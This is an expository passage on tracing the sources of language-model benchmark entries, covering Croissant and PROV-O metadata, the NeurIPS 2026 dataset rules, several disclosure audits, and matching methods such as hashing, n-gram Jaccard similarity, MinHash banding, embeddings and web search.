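A dataset can lack open access without having a dead link. In *Beyond Catalogue Counts*, Tan and Duan (2026) searched the research literature for language datasets that the main catalogues mostly miss. They found 609, of which 356 were openly available through a working link. The other 253 include datasets that people can still get by paying or through an institution, so fewer than 42% of the 609 have dead links.

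Citing a repository or homepage does not identify the entries even if the link works, and a dead link makes them harder to identify later. More precise addresses don't solve the problem of dead links on their own. Incidents1M gave a separate address for every image, and many of those addresses are now dead.

### Objections

The released file defines the test, so a researcher can run the benchmark on another model without the repository. The file is much less useful for auditing where the questions came from. An auditor has to compare the file with something outside it to find out whether an answer changed during copying, whether the 300 questions are typical of the repository, or whether they came from there at all.

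Asking the authors is also worth trying and sometimes works very well. When Liem and colleagues wrote to Keith Ito, who made a widely used speech dataset, he replied promptly and answered follow-up questions. The other authors they contacted rarely responded. Larger studies of data requests found mixed results. Briney cites one in which researchers requested data from 164 studies, received 110 replies and got the data in 51 cases. Federer cites another in which 36% of 180 authors in *Science* agreed to share data and code, although the journal required them to.

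Benchmark authors might respond more often to a question about where 300 entries came from than to a request for a whole dataset, because the question asks less of them. But they may no longer know the answer. If nobody kept the page addresses, they can only answer from memory, and a private reply helps only the person who asked.

A third reply is that readers can search for the text themselves. A program can find exact copies among the repository's 5,000 questions in seconds, and other tools can look for near-duplicates. This is the most practical remedy for existing benchmarks, though it depends on the source still being available and the entries having been only lightly edited. Web archives can help when the source has disappeared. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) revisits a Pew Research Center study of 5.4 million links and reports that 26% were dead. Archived copies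 existed for about three fifths of the dead links, or 16% of the total.

That rate is better than the 30% Jones and colleagues found, but their test was stricter because it required matching copies from before and after the publication date. An auditor who wants to know what a benchmark's makers saw needs copies that meet this stricter test, though any archived copy will do for a question that never changed.

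Finally, some entries have no outside source because the benchmark's makers wrote them. The makers can't cite a page for these entries, but they can mark them as original in the release. The mark is especially important in a benchmark that mixes original and collected entries, because without it, a reader who can't find an entry elsewhere can't tell whether the search missed its source or the makers wrote it.

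## What benchmark papers must disclose and what they do disclose

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required authors who submitted a dataset to its 2026 Evaluations and Datasets track to include a machine-readable file that gives the address of any source dataset and describes how they collected and processed the data. The makers of the invented benchmark could have met both requirements, and a reader would still have only the wording of row 412 to identify its source.

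### Croissant

The file has to be in Croissant, a format for describing machine-learning datasets. MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium, maintains the format, and its *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) sets out version 1.1. A Croissant file gives the dataset's name, licence and web address, lists the files in the release, and describes their contents, column by column for a table. It normally doesn't include the data itself. A program can use the description to load the dataset without custom code.

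MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets have Croissant metadata. This is weak evidence of careful documentation, because the hosting sites Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML generate it automatically. A site can work out column names and data types from an upload, but nothing in a file of questions and answers shows that row 412 came from a website.

Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026), in *Croissant Baker*, make a similar distinction. Their program generates Croissant files on the user's computer. It takes file sizes, checksums and column types from the data, but a person has to supply the licence, the citation and the creator's name. They suggest that an AI agent could propose these details from a dataset's documentation for a person to check. This might also work for sources that the documentation names, but not for the source of an individual row if the documentation doesn't give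 it.

Each column in a Croissant file has a property called "source", which gives the file and column in the release where a program should find the values. For the invented benchmark, the "source" of the questions would be the question column of the released file. The property is easy to misread as a record of where the questions originally came from, which it does not give.

The properties that MLCommons requires for every dataset include its creator and publication date, but not its sources. For provenance, MLCommons recommends PROV-O, a vocabulary from W3C. It describes history in terms of entities (such as a web page or a question), activities (such as copying or editing) and agents (people or software). Three of its properties matter most here:

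- prov:wasDerivedFrom links an entity to an earlier one, such as row 412 to the page with the copper exercise.
- prov:wasGeneratedBy links an entity to the activity that produced it, such as the team's copying and editing.
- prov:wasAttributedTo links an entity to an agent, such as the team member who copied the exercise.

Makers can attach these properties to a whole dataset or to parts of it. The table shows examples from the specification alongside what the invented benchmark's makers could do.

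| Provenance attached to | Example in the specification | Equivalent in the invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset | ImageNet-C, a set of altered images, derives from ImageNet | The 1,000 entries derive from a repository, a dataset and a website |
| A file | A data file comes from a web crawl in 2023 | With one file per source, each file derives from its own source |
| A column | A program produced the labels | A model extracted the answers |
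| A single value | A particular person wrote each label | The question in row 412 derives from a particular page |

Croissant 1.1 can therefore record the provenance of a single entry. In the example in the last row, a file of image labels has a column that identifies who wrote each label. The Croissant file marks this column as an annotation on the labels and links it to prov:wasAttributedTo, so a program can read who wrote each one. A benchmark's makers could add a column of source page addresses in the same way and link it to prov:wasDerivedFrom.

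This feature is optional and works only if the makers kept the addresses. Croissant gives them a standard way to label a column of addresses so software can recognise it, but a release with only questions and answers has no such column. Its makers would first have to compile a manifest, a file that lists where each entry came from and how it changed.

Croissant also has a field for checksums, which MLCommons strongly recommends for datasets with version numbers. Checksums identify the released files, not their sources, so a reader can use one to confirm that nobody has altered the invented benchmark since its publication, but not to find out which version of the repository its makers used. Even this check may be unavailable. When Al Attrach and colleagues uploaded seven datasets to Hugging Face and Kaggle, Hugging Face's automatically generated Croissant files had a placeholder link where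 individual files should have been listed with checksums, and Kaggle's had one checksum for the whole archive.

For a dataset that changes continuously, MLCommons recommends omitting the checksum of any file that is still growing and keeping the same version number when the only change is new data. Two teams could then run the same version of a growing benchmark on different questions. To repeat an earlier result, a user would have to filter the entries by date, which requires a date for each one.

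### The NeurIPS rules for 2026

NeurIPS used to call the track Datasets and Benchmarks. The conference explains in its call for papers that the new name reflects a broader interest in evaluation, including audits of existing benchmarks. Authors had to submit their papers and data by 6 May 2026.

NeurIPS first requires data to be hosted where reviewers can get it without asking the authors. It prefers Harvard Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML, but also accepts other sites and authors' own servers. If a dataset is larger than 4 GB, authors must also provide a small sample for reviewers to inspect. Papers with inaccessible data may be rejected without review, and accepted datasets must be public by the deadline for the final version of the paper.

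The core Croissant fields, such as the name, licence, files and columns, come next. The four preferred sites generate these, but authors who host their data elsewhere have to create the file themselves. Requiring a licence should reduce the number of datasets without one, which were common in the 2023 audit of training data by Mahari and colleagues. A wrong licence is harder to catch because the field is still filled in.

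The third requirement was new in 2026. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, announced that every dataset submission must also include a minimal set of eight "responsible AI" fields. Five cover the dataset's limitations, likely biases, personal or sensitive information, intended uses and social impact. One states whether the dataset contains synthetic data. The last two are prov:wasDerivedFrom and prov:wasGeneratedBy.

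For prov:wasDerivedFrom, NeurIPS asks for the URI (a standardised identifier, often a web address) of the source dataset. Authors can list several, and for synthetic data they should point to the material that seeded the generation. For the invented benchmark, they would enter the addresses of the repository, the earlier dataset and the website's homepage. This is essentially the information already in the paper, in a form that software can read. Readers still could not tell which of the 1,000 rows came from which address.

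A benchmark with a single source needs only one address, however many entries it has, so a team that takes 300 questions from a repository of 5,000 can fill in the field correctly with the repository's address. That address has the same weaknesses as a citation in the paper, and a URI does not have to link to anything. The specification's example gives the source of ImageNet-C as "urn:dataset:ImageNet", a name without a location or version.

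NeurIPS also asks authors to describe, under prov:wasGeneratedBy, the collection period and methods, the people and software involved, how annotators labelled the data, and any cleaning or filtering, so that others can reproduce the process. A full answer could identify every entry. For example, if a team states which commit of the repository it took, and that it kept all questions marked "physics" and removed those with images, anyone with that commit could repeat the steps and compare the result with the release.

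This would not work for exercises that a team picked by hand, even if the team's description is honest. Authors can also give very little detail. In the specification's ImageNet-C example, the only information about how the dataset was created is the label "Corruption Transformation".

How much a benchmark must disclose about its sources depends on how it is packaged. NeurIPS requires a separate Croissant file for each dataset in a submission, including processed versions of existing datasets. If the makers of the invented benchmark published its entries as three datasets, one per source, each row's source would be known. If they merged and shuffled the entries into a single dataset first, they would only have to list the three source addresses for the dataset as a whole.

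Authors who submit an executable environment, such as a simulated website for testing AI agents, must provide the code but do not have to follow the dataset-hosting rules, even though the tasks in the environment can also have sources. For example, a team might adapt 200 shopping tasks from an earlier benchmark and package them with the program that runs them. The rules also do not apply to benchmarks published elsewhere, such as those that companies release with a blog post.

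### How NeurIPS checks the fields

Authors must run their Croissant file through a validator before they submit. A public copy of the NeurIPS validator lists four checks: that the file is valid JSON, that it follows the Croissant schema, that it has all the required responsible-AI fields, and that the records load within a reasonable time. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* shows authors which responsible-AI fields are present and lets them fill in the rest.

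None of these checks involves comparing an entry with its source. If the makers of the invented benchmark mistakenly entered the address of a different physics website, the file could still pass. NeurIPS tells authors that reviewers will look for the responsible-AI information and that leaving it out may be grounds for rejection, but the published rules describe reviewers checking only that the information is present. A careful reviewer could also search the cited website for a few of the questions, which would be a valuable check.

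This division of labour is reasonable for a conference with many submissions, since software can detect a missing field in seconds, while a person might need an hour to trace a handful of questions. However, a validated Croissant file is evidence only that the authors named a source, not that the entries match it.

### Datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposed a forerunner of the responsible-AI fields: the datasheet, a document in which a dataset's makers answer standard questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and processed the data, and who will maintain it. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* presents its newer format partly as a way to make such existing documentation machine-readable, and so easier to find and reuse.

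In a datasheet, a team can explain in prose what would be awkward to express as structured data, such as that two members browsed a physics website for a week and picked exercises that seemed hard. Al Attrach and colleagues think datasheets are still necessary because Croissant describes a dataset's structure but not how people collected the data. The NeurIPS fields now record some of this information. But a datasheet, like the minimal NeurIPS metadata, can be thorough without identifying any single entry.

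### What four audits measured

Audits can show whether authors disclose what the rules require. In *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2024) wrote that it was still uncertain whether researchers managed datasets consistently, despite years of checklists and documentation schemes.

Four audits provide some evidence, although each measures something close to the traceability of entries rather than traceability itself. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks, and Al Attrach and colleagues counted Croissant files among the papers in the 2025 NeurIPS track. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored well-known benchmark papers on how much they report. The fourth is the older audit by Mahari and colleagues.

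| Audit | What it covers | Closest measure to traceability | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | 445 benchmark papers | The type of source | Which entry came from where |
| Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 12 benchmark papers | Whether a reader can identify the benchmark's version | What lies behind that version |
| Al Attrach and colleagues | 497 conference papers | Whether a Croissant file exists | What the file records about sources |
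| Mahari and colleagues | Over 1,800 training datasets | Whether the licence is present and correct | The source of single entries |

Mahari and colleagues' licence figures are mainly of historical interest here, as evidence from 2023 that sites hosting datasets often omitted or misstated basic facts about them.

### Source types and sampling in 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues came closest to addressing the question of origin. They searched 46,114 papers from six conferences and found 2,189 with their keywords in the title or abstract. A language model narrowed these to 522, and expert reviewers kept 445. One reviewer read each paper and filled in a questionnaire. A second person then sorted the answers into simpler categories, which the first reviewer checked.

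Reviewers answered the question about sources by choosing one or more types, such as "modified from another benchmark" or "real task examples". For the invented benchmark, a reviewer would probably record an earlier benchmark and some other existing material. That answer would be correct but less specific than the paper, which at least names the sources.

The review also recorded how benchmark makers chose their entries. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, they used only convenience sampling, taking whatever was readily available. In 55.2%, they used at least some targeted sampling, choosing entries to cover a defined area. In 46.2%, they selected entries from a larger set using stated criteria, and in 17.1% they used some random sampling. Of these methods, stated criteria are probably the easiest for an outsider to repeat.

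The sampling figures are shaky, however. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and Bean and colleagues measured their agreement with a statistic called the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

P is the share of papers on which the reviewers agreed, and k is the number of possible answers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For questions with several answers, Bean and colleagues counted two reviewers as agreeing if they shared more than 30% of the options that either chose. For example, if one reviewer chose only "another benchmark" and the other chose that and two more types, they shared one option out of three and were counted as agreeing.

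This turns each paper into a yes-or-no case, so k is 2 and the formula becomes κ = 2P − 1. For source type, κ was 0.561, which means the reviewers agreed on about 78% of the papers. For sampling method, κ was 0.122, which means they agreed on about 56%, compared with the 50% that the formula expects by chance. The source type figures are therefore usable with some caution, but the sampling figures are too unreliable to support precise claims about benchmarks in general.

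For 95% of the papers, reviewers agreed on whether the benchmark was publicly available. They agreed much less often on where its questions came from, partly because there are more possible answers. It is also harder to work out a source from a paper than to see that a link exists.

The reviewers' answers are public in Hugging Face's *construct-validity-review*, and some rows show that a benchmark's data can be public while its origin remains unclear. For example, SCiPS-QA, a set of 742 yes-or-no science questions, has a public data file. The reviewer noted that the benchmark includes topics and dates, but recorded the source of the questions as "Not explained" and the sampling method as "Unknown".

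In other rows, the categories can overlap. RoTBench tests whether models choose the right software tool when the tool's name or description contains errors. The reviewer listed its source type only as "procedurally generated", but a note in the same row describes it as an existing benchmark with small changes. If other reviewers made similar choices, the review's figure of 42.6% for benchmarks that reuse earlier ones is too low. RoTBench's reviewer also complained that the paper explains almost nothing about the dataset it builds on.

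The paper also describes its 38.2% figure in two ways, first as the share of benchmarks that use human exams and other pre-existing sources, then as the share that reuse earlier benchmarks or exams. The second description cannot be right, because 42.6% reuse earlier benchmarks alone.

The questionnaire included a question about metadata, which reviewers answered yes 322 times and no 126 times. These answers don't show whether entries are traceable, because reviewers received only topic and difficulty as examples of metadata and were told to judge from the paper without looking in the dataset. A yes could therefore mean only that each question has a difficulty label, and a benchmark with an exact page address for each question would get a no if its paper didn't mention the addresses.

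Some of the metadata concerns where entries came from. For RAGTruth, a benchmark for detecting false statements in generated text, the reviewer listed an index of source information and the source of the original content. A benchmark on slang, built from film subtitles, includes a movie identifier. Such details could help a reader trace an entry, but the questionnaire has no separate category for them, so the review doesn't show how common they are.

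### Disclosure scores for twelve papers

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi set out to check how much benchmark papers disclose about how their tests were run. They had found two reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, for nominally the same model, that differed by about ten points, and after an afternoon of reading they could not tell why.

An audit covered eight agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and WebArena, and four older ones with fixed questions: MMLU, HumanEval, GSM8K and MBPP. One auditor read each paper and its public repository and scored disclosure as 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five areas: the benchmark's identity, the harness, the model settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. Each benchmark's overall score is the average of the areas that apply to it. The agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66.

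None of the five areas covers where the entries came from. The closest is identity, which covers the benchmark's version, the subset of entries and the grader's version. A full score for identity means that a reader can tell which release the researchers ran, but it doesn't mean the reader can trace an entry in that release to its source.

MMLU and SWE-bench show why a disclosure score should not be used as a stand-in for traceability. MMLU received the maximum of 1 for identity and 0.5 overall. SWE-bench received 0.5 for identity and 0.2 overall, tied for the lowest overall score of the twelve. Yet SWE-bench gives the original code change for each entry, while MMLU probably has no source field. These two examples cannot establish a general pattern.

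The averages need some caution because twelve papers are a small sample and the auditor reviewed each one only once. For OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor had only the abstract and the repository, because the web version of the paper failed to load. The text also gives all eight agent benchmarks 0.5 for identity, while the score table gives AgentBench 1.

The harness area, which applies only to agent benchmarks, slightly raises the agent papers' average. They average 0.44 on the harness, and leaving it out would lower their overall average from 0.38 to 0.36. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, who assigned these scores, suggest instead that the harness area lowers the average. The gap between the two groups comes from the other areas, especially cost, where every agent benchmark scored 0.

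They found no false statements, and every score of 0 reflected missing information. They conclude that evaluation software should record these details automatically, since reviewers cannot recover what nobody wrote down. This may also apply to provenance. A program that copies questions from a website could save each page's address as it runs. Automating the record is harder when a person picks the questions by hand.

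### Croissant files in the 2025 NeurIPS track

Al Attrach and colleagues ran the largest of the three recent audits by number of papers. They tried to download a Croissant file for each of the 497 papers accepted to the 2025 Datasets and Benchmarks track and succeeded for 426 (85.7%).

Almost all of the remaining 14.3% had no public dataset address, so the figure does not mean that one paper in seven ignored the rules. Of the 497 papers, 72 had no such address, and only three of these had a Croissant file. Of the 425 papers with an address, 423 (99.5%) had a Croissant file. Al Attrach and colleagues note that the papers without an address often present a method, a framework or a testing protocol. NeurIPS's *DatasetsBenchmarks FAQ* confirms that benchmarks consisting only of an environment did not have to follow the data-hosting rules that year.

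The breakdown by subject fits this explanation. Croissant files were available for 152 of the 165 papers on language and LLMs, but for only 6 of the 16 on reinforcement learning, a field that often trains and tests models in simulated environments. The track also covers training data and subjects such as physics and health, so the overall percentage does not describe LLM benchmarks alone.

The rate is high among papers with a dataset address largely because the file is generated automatically. Hugging Face hosted 321 of the datasets and Kaggle another 36, and both create the file for their users. A requirement can therefore achieve nearly complete coverage when hosting sites create most of the files. Provenance is harder to cover because authors have to supply the information themselves.

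Al Attrach and colleagues also compared the contents of some files, but only to test their own program. For 25 datasets from the track, they checked whether the program assigned the same data types to columns as the Croissant files submitted with the papers. The types matched for 97.9% of 235 columns, which is good evidence that the program can distinguish numbers from text. The comparison did not cover sources, and the 2025 papers came before the responsible-AI fields became compulsory.

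### The count that is missing

An auditor would have to open the releases to measure how traceable their entries are. The auditor could start with Bean and colleagues' public answers, which include a column for each benchmark's location, draw 100 of the 445 benchmarks at random, look for a source field in each release, and try to trace a few entries back to their sources. A sample of that size would be enough to estimate the share of benchmarks with a source field to within about 9 percentage points. The work would take 100 hours at an hour per benchmark, which is roughly what Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi allowed for each paper. Some of that time would be spent finding the files, since the location given for MAFALDA and NewTerm, two of the benchmarks in the review, is only "GitHub".

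A test of the 2026 NeurIPS papers would be quicker but narrower. Their Croissant files should all contain prov:wasDerivedFrom, so a program could count how many give one address for the whole dataset and how many link individual entries to their sources. The counts would not show whether those links are correct, so someone would still need to compare a sample of entries with the sources.

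## Matching released entries to their sources

A reviewer who wants to trace row 412 has the released file and the three sources named in the paper, but no label linking the row to a source. The table lists ten steps the reviewer can take, ordered roughly by how long they take. The times are estimates for the invented benchmark's 1,000 entries and assume the reviewer can write a short program.

| Step | What to do | Rough time |
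|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open every cited address | Minutes |
| 2 | Compare the entry counts in the paper and the release | Minutes |
| 3 | Fix a snapshot of each source | Under an hour |
| 4 | Check that the source is older than the benchmark | Under an hour |
| 5 | Normalise the text | An hour or two |
| 6 | Look for exact matches with hashes | Seconds |
| 7 | Look for near-duplicates | Minutes |
| 8 | Look for matches in meaning | An hour or two |
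| 9 | Search the web | Several hours |
| 10 | Judge the doubtful cases by eye | A few minutes per entry |

A question can appear in more than one source, so the reviewer should compare every row with all three. Only rows that remain unmatched need the slower steps.

### Before comparing any text

The invented paper gives two web addresses and the name of a dataset. The reviewer looks up the dataset and opens each address, noting where it leads and whether the page has questions of the right kind. Some addresses, like those in TruthfulQA's records, lead to pages that only support the answers. Saving each page in a web archive protects the rest of the work if the page later changes.

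Next, the release should have 1,000 distinct rows, equal to the sum of the paper's counts for each source (300, 500 and 200). If the earlier dataset has only 450 questions, it can't have supplied 500 different ones. A mismatch in the totals is a quick sign that the paper and the files describe different versions, though matching totals prove little.

The best snapshot of the repository is the last commit before the team copied its questions. If the paper doesn't give that date, the benchmark's release date is the latest it could be. Git, which most such repositories use, can also list the commits that added or removed a given phrase, which helps if the maintainers have since reworded or deleted a question. For the earlier dataset, the equivalent is a numbered version on its hosting site, and for the website, it is an archived copy.

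Software can do much of the work of collecting a benchmark's files. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that downloads these files and lists the location of each task's instructions, solution and other materials in a uniform format in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. They used it on 168 benchmarks with 34,285 tasks, without rewriting the agent's instructions for each benchmark. A second agent then looked for defects and reported major ones in 25.7% of the tasks. Its defect categories cover unclear instructions, faulty environments and unfair grading, but not where a task came from. A source check could start from the files the first agent collected.

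The exercise also has to have appeared in the source before the benchmark's release. The repository's age isn't enough, since a repository founded in 2019 can gain questions in 2025. If the copper exercise first appears in the repository a month after the benchmark's release, somebody may have copied it from the benchmark, or both may have taken it from somewhere else. A copy in a public web archive is better evidence than a Git date, because the person who makes a commit can set its date, while neither the benchmark's makers nor the source's owners control when the archive captured the copy.

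### Exact matches

Two copies of a question often differ in ways no reader would notice. Huang and colleagues show pairs of maths problems that differ only in details such as spaces, line breaks and the marks around a formula. Normalising the text before the comparison removes such differences, usually by lowercasing it, reducing each run of spaces to one and dropping punctuation. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), which compares training tasks with test tasks, also applies Unicode NFKC, a standard that merges different encodings of the same character. For example, it turns the single symbol "℃" into a degree sign followed by a C. The pipeline in *What Should We Remove?* (2026), a study of how to remove test questions from training data, also normalises the typesetting commands in formulas.

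Normalising too much can produce false matches. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of pages from German academic websites, also normalises numbers, which is reasonable for long documents but risky for exercises. If every number becomes the same symbol, the copper exercise will match a version with a 3 kg block, which has a different answer.

Datasets also add text of their own, such as an instruction to reply with a single letter. Huang and colleagues inspected 30 to 50 examples from each dataset by hand to separate these additions from the questions. Multiple-choice questions are worth comparing without their options, because the benchmark's makers may have shuffled the options or added new ones, as with MMLU-Pro.

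A program can then use hashes to find exact matches. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of text, like a file's checksum. Two different questions are so unlikely to share a hash by accident that a reviewer can ignore the possibility. Huang and colleagues used SHA-1, which produces a 40-character code. For the invented benchmark, the program would hash the 5,000 questions in the repository, index the hashes and look up the hash of each released row.

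The reviewer has to split the web page into exercises or search it for the text of each row, because a hash of the whole page would also cover headings, solutions and other exercises. Even then, row 412 will not match, because the editor changed the exercise's ending.

### Near-duplicates

A more forgiving method breaks each text into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and measures how many the two texts share. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of different n-grams that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in at least one:

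J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The two short questions "How much heat does the copper block give off?" and "How much heat does the copper block release?" compare as follows when n = 3.

| Where the 3-gram appears | 3-grams | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions | how much heat; much heat does; heat does the; does the copper; the copper block | 5 |
| Only the first | copper block give; block give off | 2 |
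| Only the second | copper block release | 1 |

The Jaccard similarity is 5 / (5 + 2 + 1), or 0.625. A reader would call these the same question, but the score is well below 0.8, a common threshold for near-duplicates, used for example in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali web pages. This threshold works better for documents than for questions because a small edit changes a large share of a short text's n-grams.

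Longer n-grams are stricter still. With n = 8, the two questions share no n-grams, and with n = 13, neither is long enough to contain one. Developers who search training data for test questions still often use long n-grams, because short overlaps often occur by chance in a huge collection of text. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open language models, uses n-grams of both 8 and 13 words. A reviewer with one cited repository of 5,000 questions can use 3-grams and read through some false matches.

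The copper exercise shows how editing lowers the score. Suppose the website's version was "How much heat does a 2 kg copper block give off when it cools from 80 °C to 20 °C? Use the table above." The release replaces the last sentence with "The specific heat of copper is 385 J/(kg K)." After normalising, the first 20 words are identical, counting numbers and units as words. Of the 32 distinct 3-grams, 18 appear in both versions, 4 only on the website and 10 only in the release, so the Jaccard similarity is 18/32, or 0.56.

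Containment, the share of one text's n-grams that also appear in another, is a useful second measure here because additions to the second text don't lower it. Row 412 contains 18 of the website version's 22 3-grams, or 82%. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, shows what Jaccard similarity can miss. After removing near-duplicates, its makers tested 2,944 sampled documents for containment and found that 180, about 6%, were still at least half contained in the training texts.

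The opposite error is to match unrelated questions because they share a stock phrase, such as "which of the following is the most likely". *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* treats short shared phrases as a reason to look closer, not as proof of copying. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes giving rare n-grams more weight than common ones and requiring short questions to match more closely than long ones. The stricter rule for short questions is sensible for cleaning training data, but a reviewer tracing short, edited questions may want to relax it.

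### MinHash and banding

Comparing 1,000 rows with 5,000 questions takes 5 million comparisons, or five seconds at a microsecond each. Even if each took a hundred times as long, the job would finish in under ten minutes, so the reviewer can simply calculate every Jaccard similarity for a source of this size. Larger collections need a shortcut. The textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* gives the example of comparing a million documents with one another, which means half a trillion pairs and would take almost six days at a microsecond per comparison.

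MinHash replaces each text with a short signature used to estimate Jaccard similarity. For example, if the eight 3-grams from the two short questions are listed in random order, each question's result is the first 3-gram on the list that it contains. The results match if the top 3-gram is one of the five that the questions share, and differ if it is one of the three that only one question contains. The probability of a match is therefore 5/8, which equals the Jaccard similarity.

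Repeating this with 100 random orders gives each question a signature of 100 results. The share of positions where two signatures agree estimates the similarity of the two questions. For k orders, the standard error is √(J(1 − J)/k), or about 0.05 here. Programs use hash functions to imitate the random orders because shuffling millions of n-grams would take too long.

Comparing every pair of signatures would still be slow, so the program divides each signature into b bands of r results. Two texts become a candidate pair if they agree on every result in at least one band. For texts with Jaccard similarity s, the probability follows in four steps:

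- They agree on all r results in a given band with probability s^r.
- They differ somewhere in that band with probability 1 − s^r.
- They differ somewhere in every one of the b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
- They agree on at least one whole band with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

With r = 5 and b = 20, a pair with similarity 0.8 agrees on a given band with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Across 20 bands, it has a 99.96% chance of agreeing on at least one and becoming a candidate. A pair with similarity 0.4 becomes a candidate only about 19% of the time. The program can find candidates by looking up whole bands in an index, much as it looks up hashes, so it doesn't have to compare most of the other pairs.

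The choice of r and b matters a lot for edited entries. The next table applies the formula to four published settings and uses row 412 and its original as the middle case.

| Setting | Where it appears | Chance at 0.8 | Chance for row 412 (0.56) | Chance at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bands of 8 | *Wieszcz-XIX* | 77% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 14 bands of 8 | *RefinedGAW* | 92% | 13% | 0.9% |
| 20 bands of 5 | *Finding Similar Items* | 99.96% | 69% | 19% |
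| 16 bands of 4 | *SomaliWeb v1* | 99.98% | 82% | 34% |

*SomaliWeb v1* itself states a slightly lower figure, 98.4%, for its setting at 0.8, but the formula gives 99.98%.

All four settings find most pairs at 0.8, but the two with bands of 8 would usually miss row 412. Such misses are acceptable when removing near-identical documents from a large collection. A reviewer tracing entries should choose shorter bands, which miss fewer matches but return more false candidates.

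Near-duplicate candidates still need checking, because only 19% to 67% of those in *RefinedGAW*, depending on the comparison, had an exact Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more. *SomaliWeb v1* calculates the exact similarity of every candidate pair and discards those below 0.8. A reviewer can do the same with a lower threshold, perhaps 0.4, and have a person make the final decision on the remaining pairs.

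### Matching by meaning

Paraphrasing can make all of these methods fail. "Find the energy released when two kilograms of copper cool by sixty degrees" shares no 3-grams with row 412. Translation has the same effect, and *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its search will not find paraphrased or translated questions.

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and tends to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions in which two such lists point:

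cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is a fraction. The top is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions in two lists. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the calculation is the same with two. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and lists at right angles score 0.

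This method can wrongly match questions that have similar meanings but different origins. An exercise about a 3 kg aluminium pan that cools from 90 °C to 30 °C has the same subject and task as row 412, so its embedding will probably be close to that row's. A physics website may have dozens of similar exercises.

A rewritten news report can be only slightly closer in meaning to the original than an independent report of the same event. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found a median similarity to the original of 0.89 to 0.98 for rewrites and 0.84 to 0.94 for independent reports, depending on the measure of meaning. With so much overlap, no single threshold would separate the two groups well. The study did not cover exam questions, but exercises on one topic are probably at least as alike as two reports of one event.

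Cosine similarity is therefore better for ranking candidates than for deciding between them. For each test question, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* selects the 20 closest training texts by a combined score, plus the top two on each separate measure. A language model then examines those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 or an n-gram overlap of at least 0.5. In *What Should We Remove?*, a language model labels some candidates "same", "subsumes", "variant" or "different". Both pipelines look for test questions in training data, but a reviewer could use a language model similarly to sort possible sources.

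Specific details can also help match an entry to its source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* found that counting shared names was the best single measure, or tied for the best, on every set of articles that a language model had rewritten. In exercises, numbers could serve the same purpose. Many questions involve copper, but few combine 2 kg, 80 °C and 20 °C, so candidates that share all three are worth reading first.

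### Searching the web

If the cited website has closed, or its homepage leads to thousands of pages, the reviewer can search the web for a question's wording. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of search in *BenchMarker*, a tool built to help people find flawed multiple-choice questions, and measured how well the search works. The tool's other two checks look for answer options that reveal the correct choice and for badly written questions.

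BenchMarker sends a question and its reference answer to a search service. A language model then checks whether the results contain the question itself, exactly or almost exactly. A page that only contains the relevant fact does not count, because the aim is to find out whether a model could have memorised the question.

To test the search, the team chose 229 questions from 12 benchmarks, including some BenchMarker had flagged and some it had not. A researcher looked for each question on four public search engines and recorded whether it appeared. A second researcher repeated 50 of these searches, and the two agreed 84% of the time, so the human labels are imperfect.

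The best combination was Google's search service with GPT-5 as the judge. Three figures describe how it did:

- Its accuracy was 0.71, meaning that it agreed with the human label on 71% of the questions.
- Its precision was 0.86, meaning that 86% of the questions it flagged were online according to the human labels.
- Its F1 score was 0.68. This combines precision with recall, the share of the online questions that it found, using the formula 2PR/(P + R).

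The precision and F1 score imply a recall of about 0.56, so the program missed nearly half of the questions that people could find. Its F1 score is no better than the 0.70 that a program would get by flagging every question, since 54% of the questions in this sample were online. The program's value is in its precision, because the questions it reports as online usually are. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that a question is not online.

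Most of the misses came from Google's search service, not from the language model. Balepur and colleagues calculated that a perfect judge given the same search results would have had an accuracy of only 0.80, which implies that the service returned nothing for about 45 of the 123 questions that people had found. They explain that the service gives programs only some of the results that people get from the public search engine. A reviewer whose program finds nothing should repeat the search in an ordinary browser, at least for a sample of the questions.

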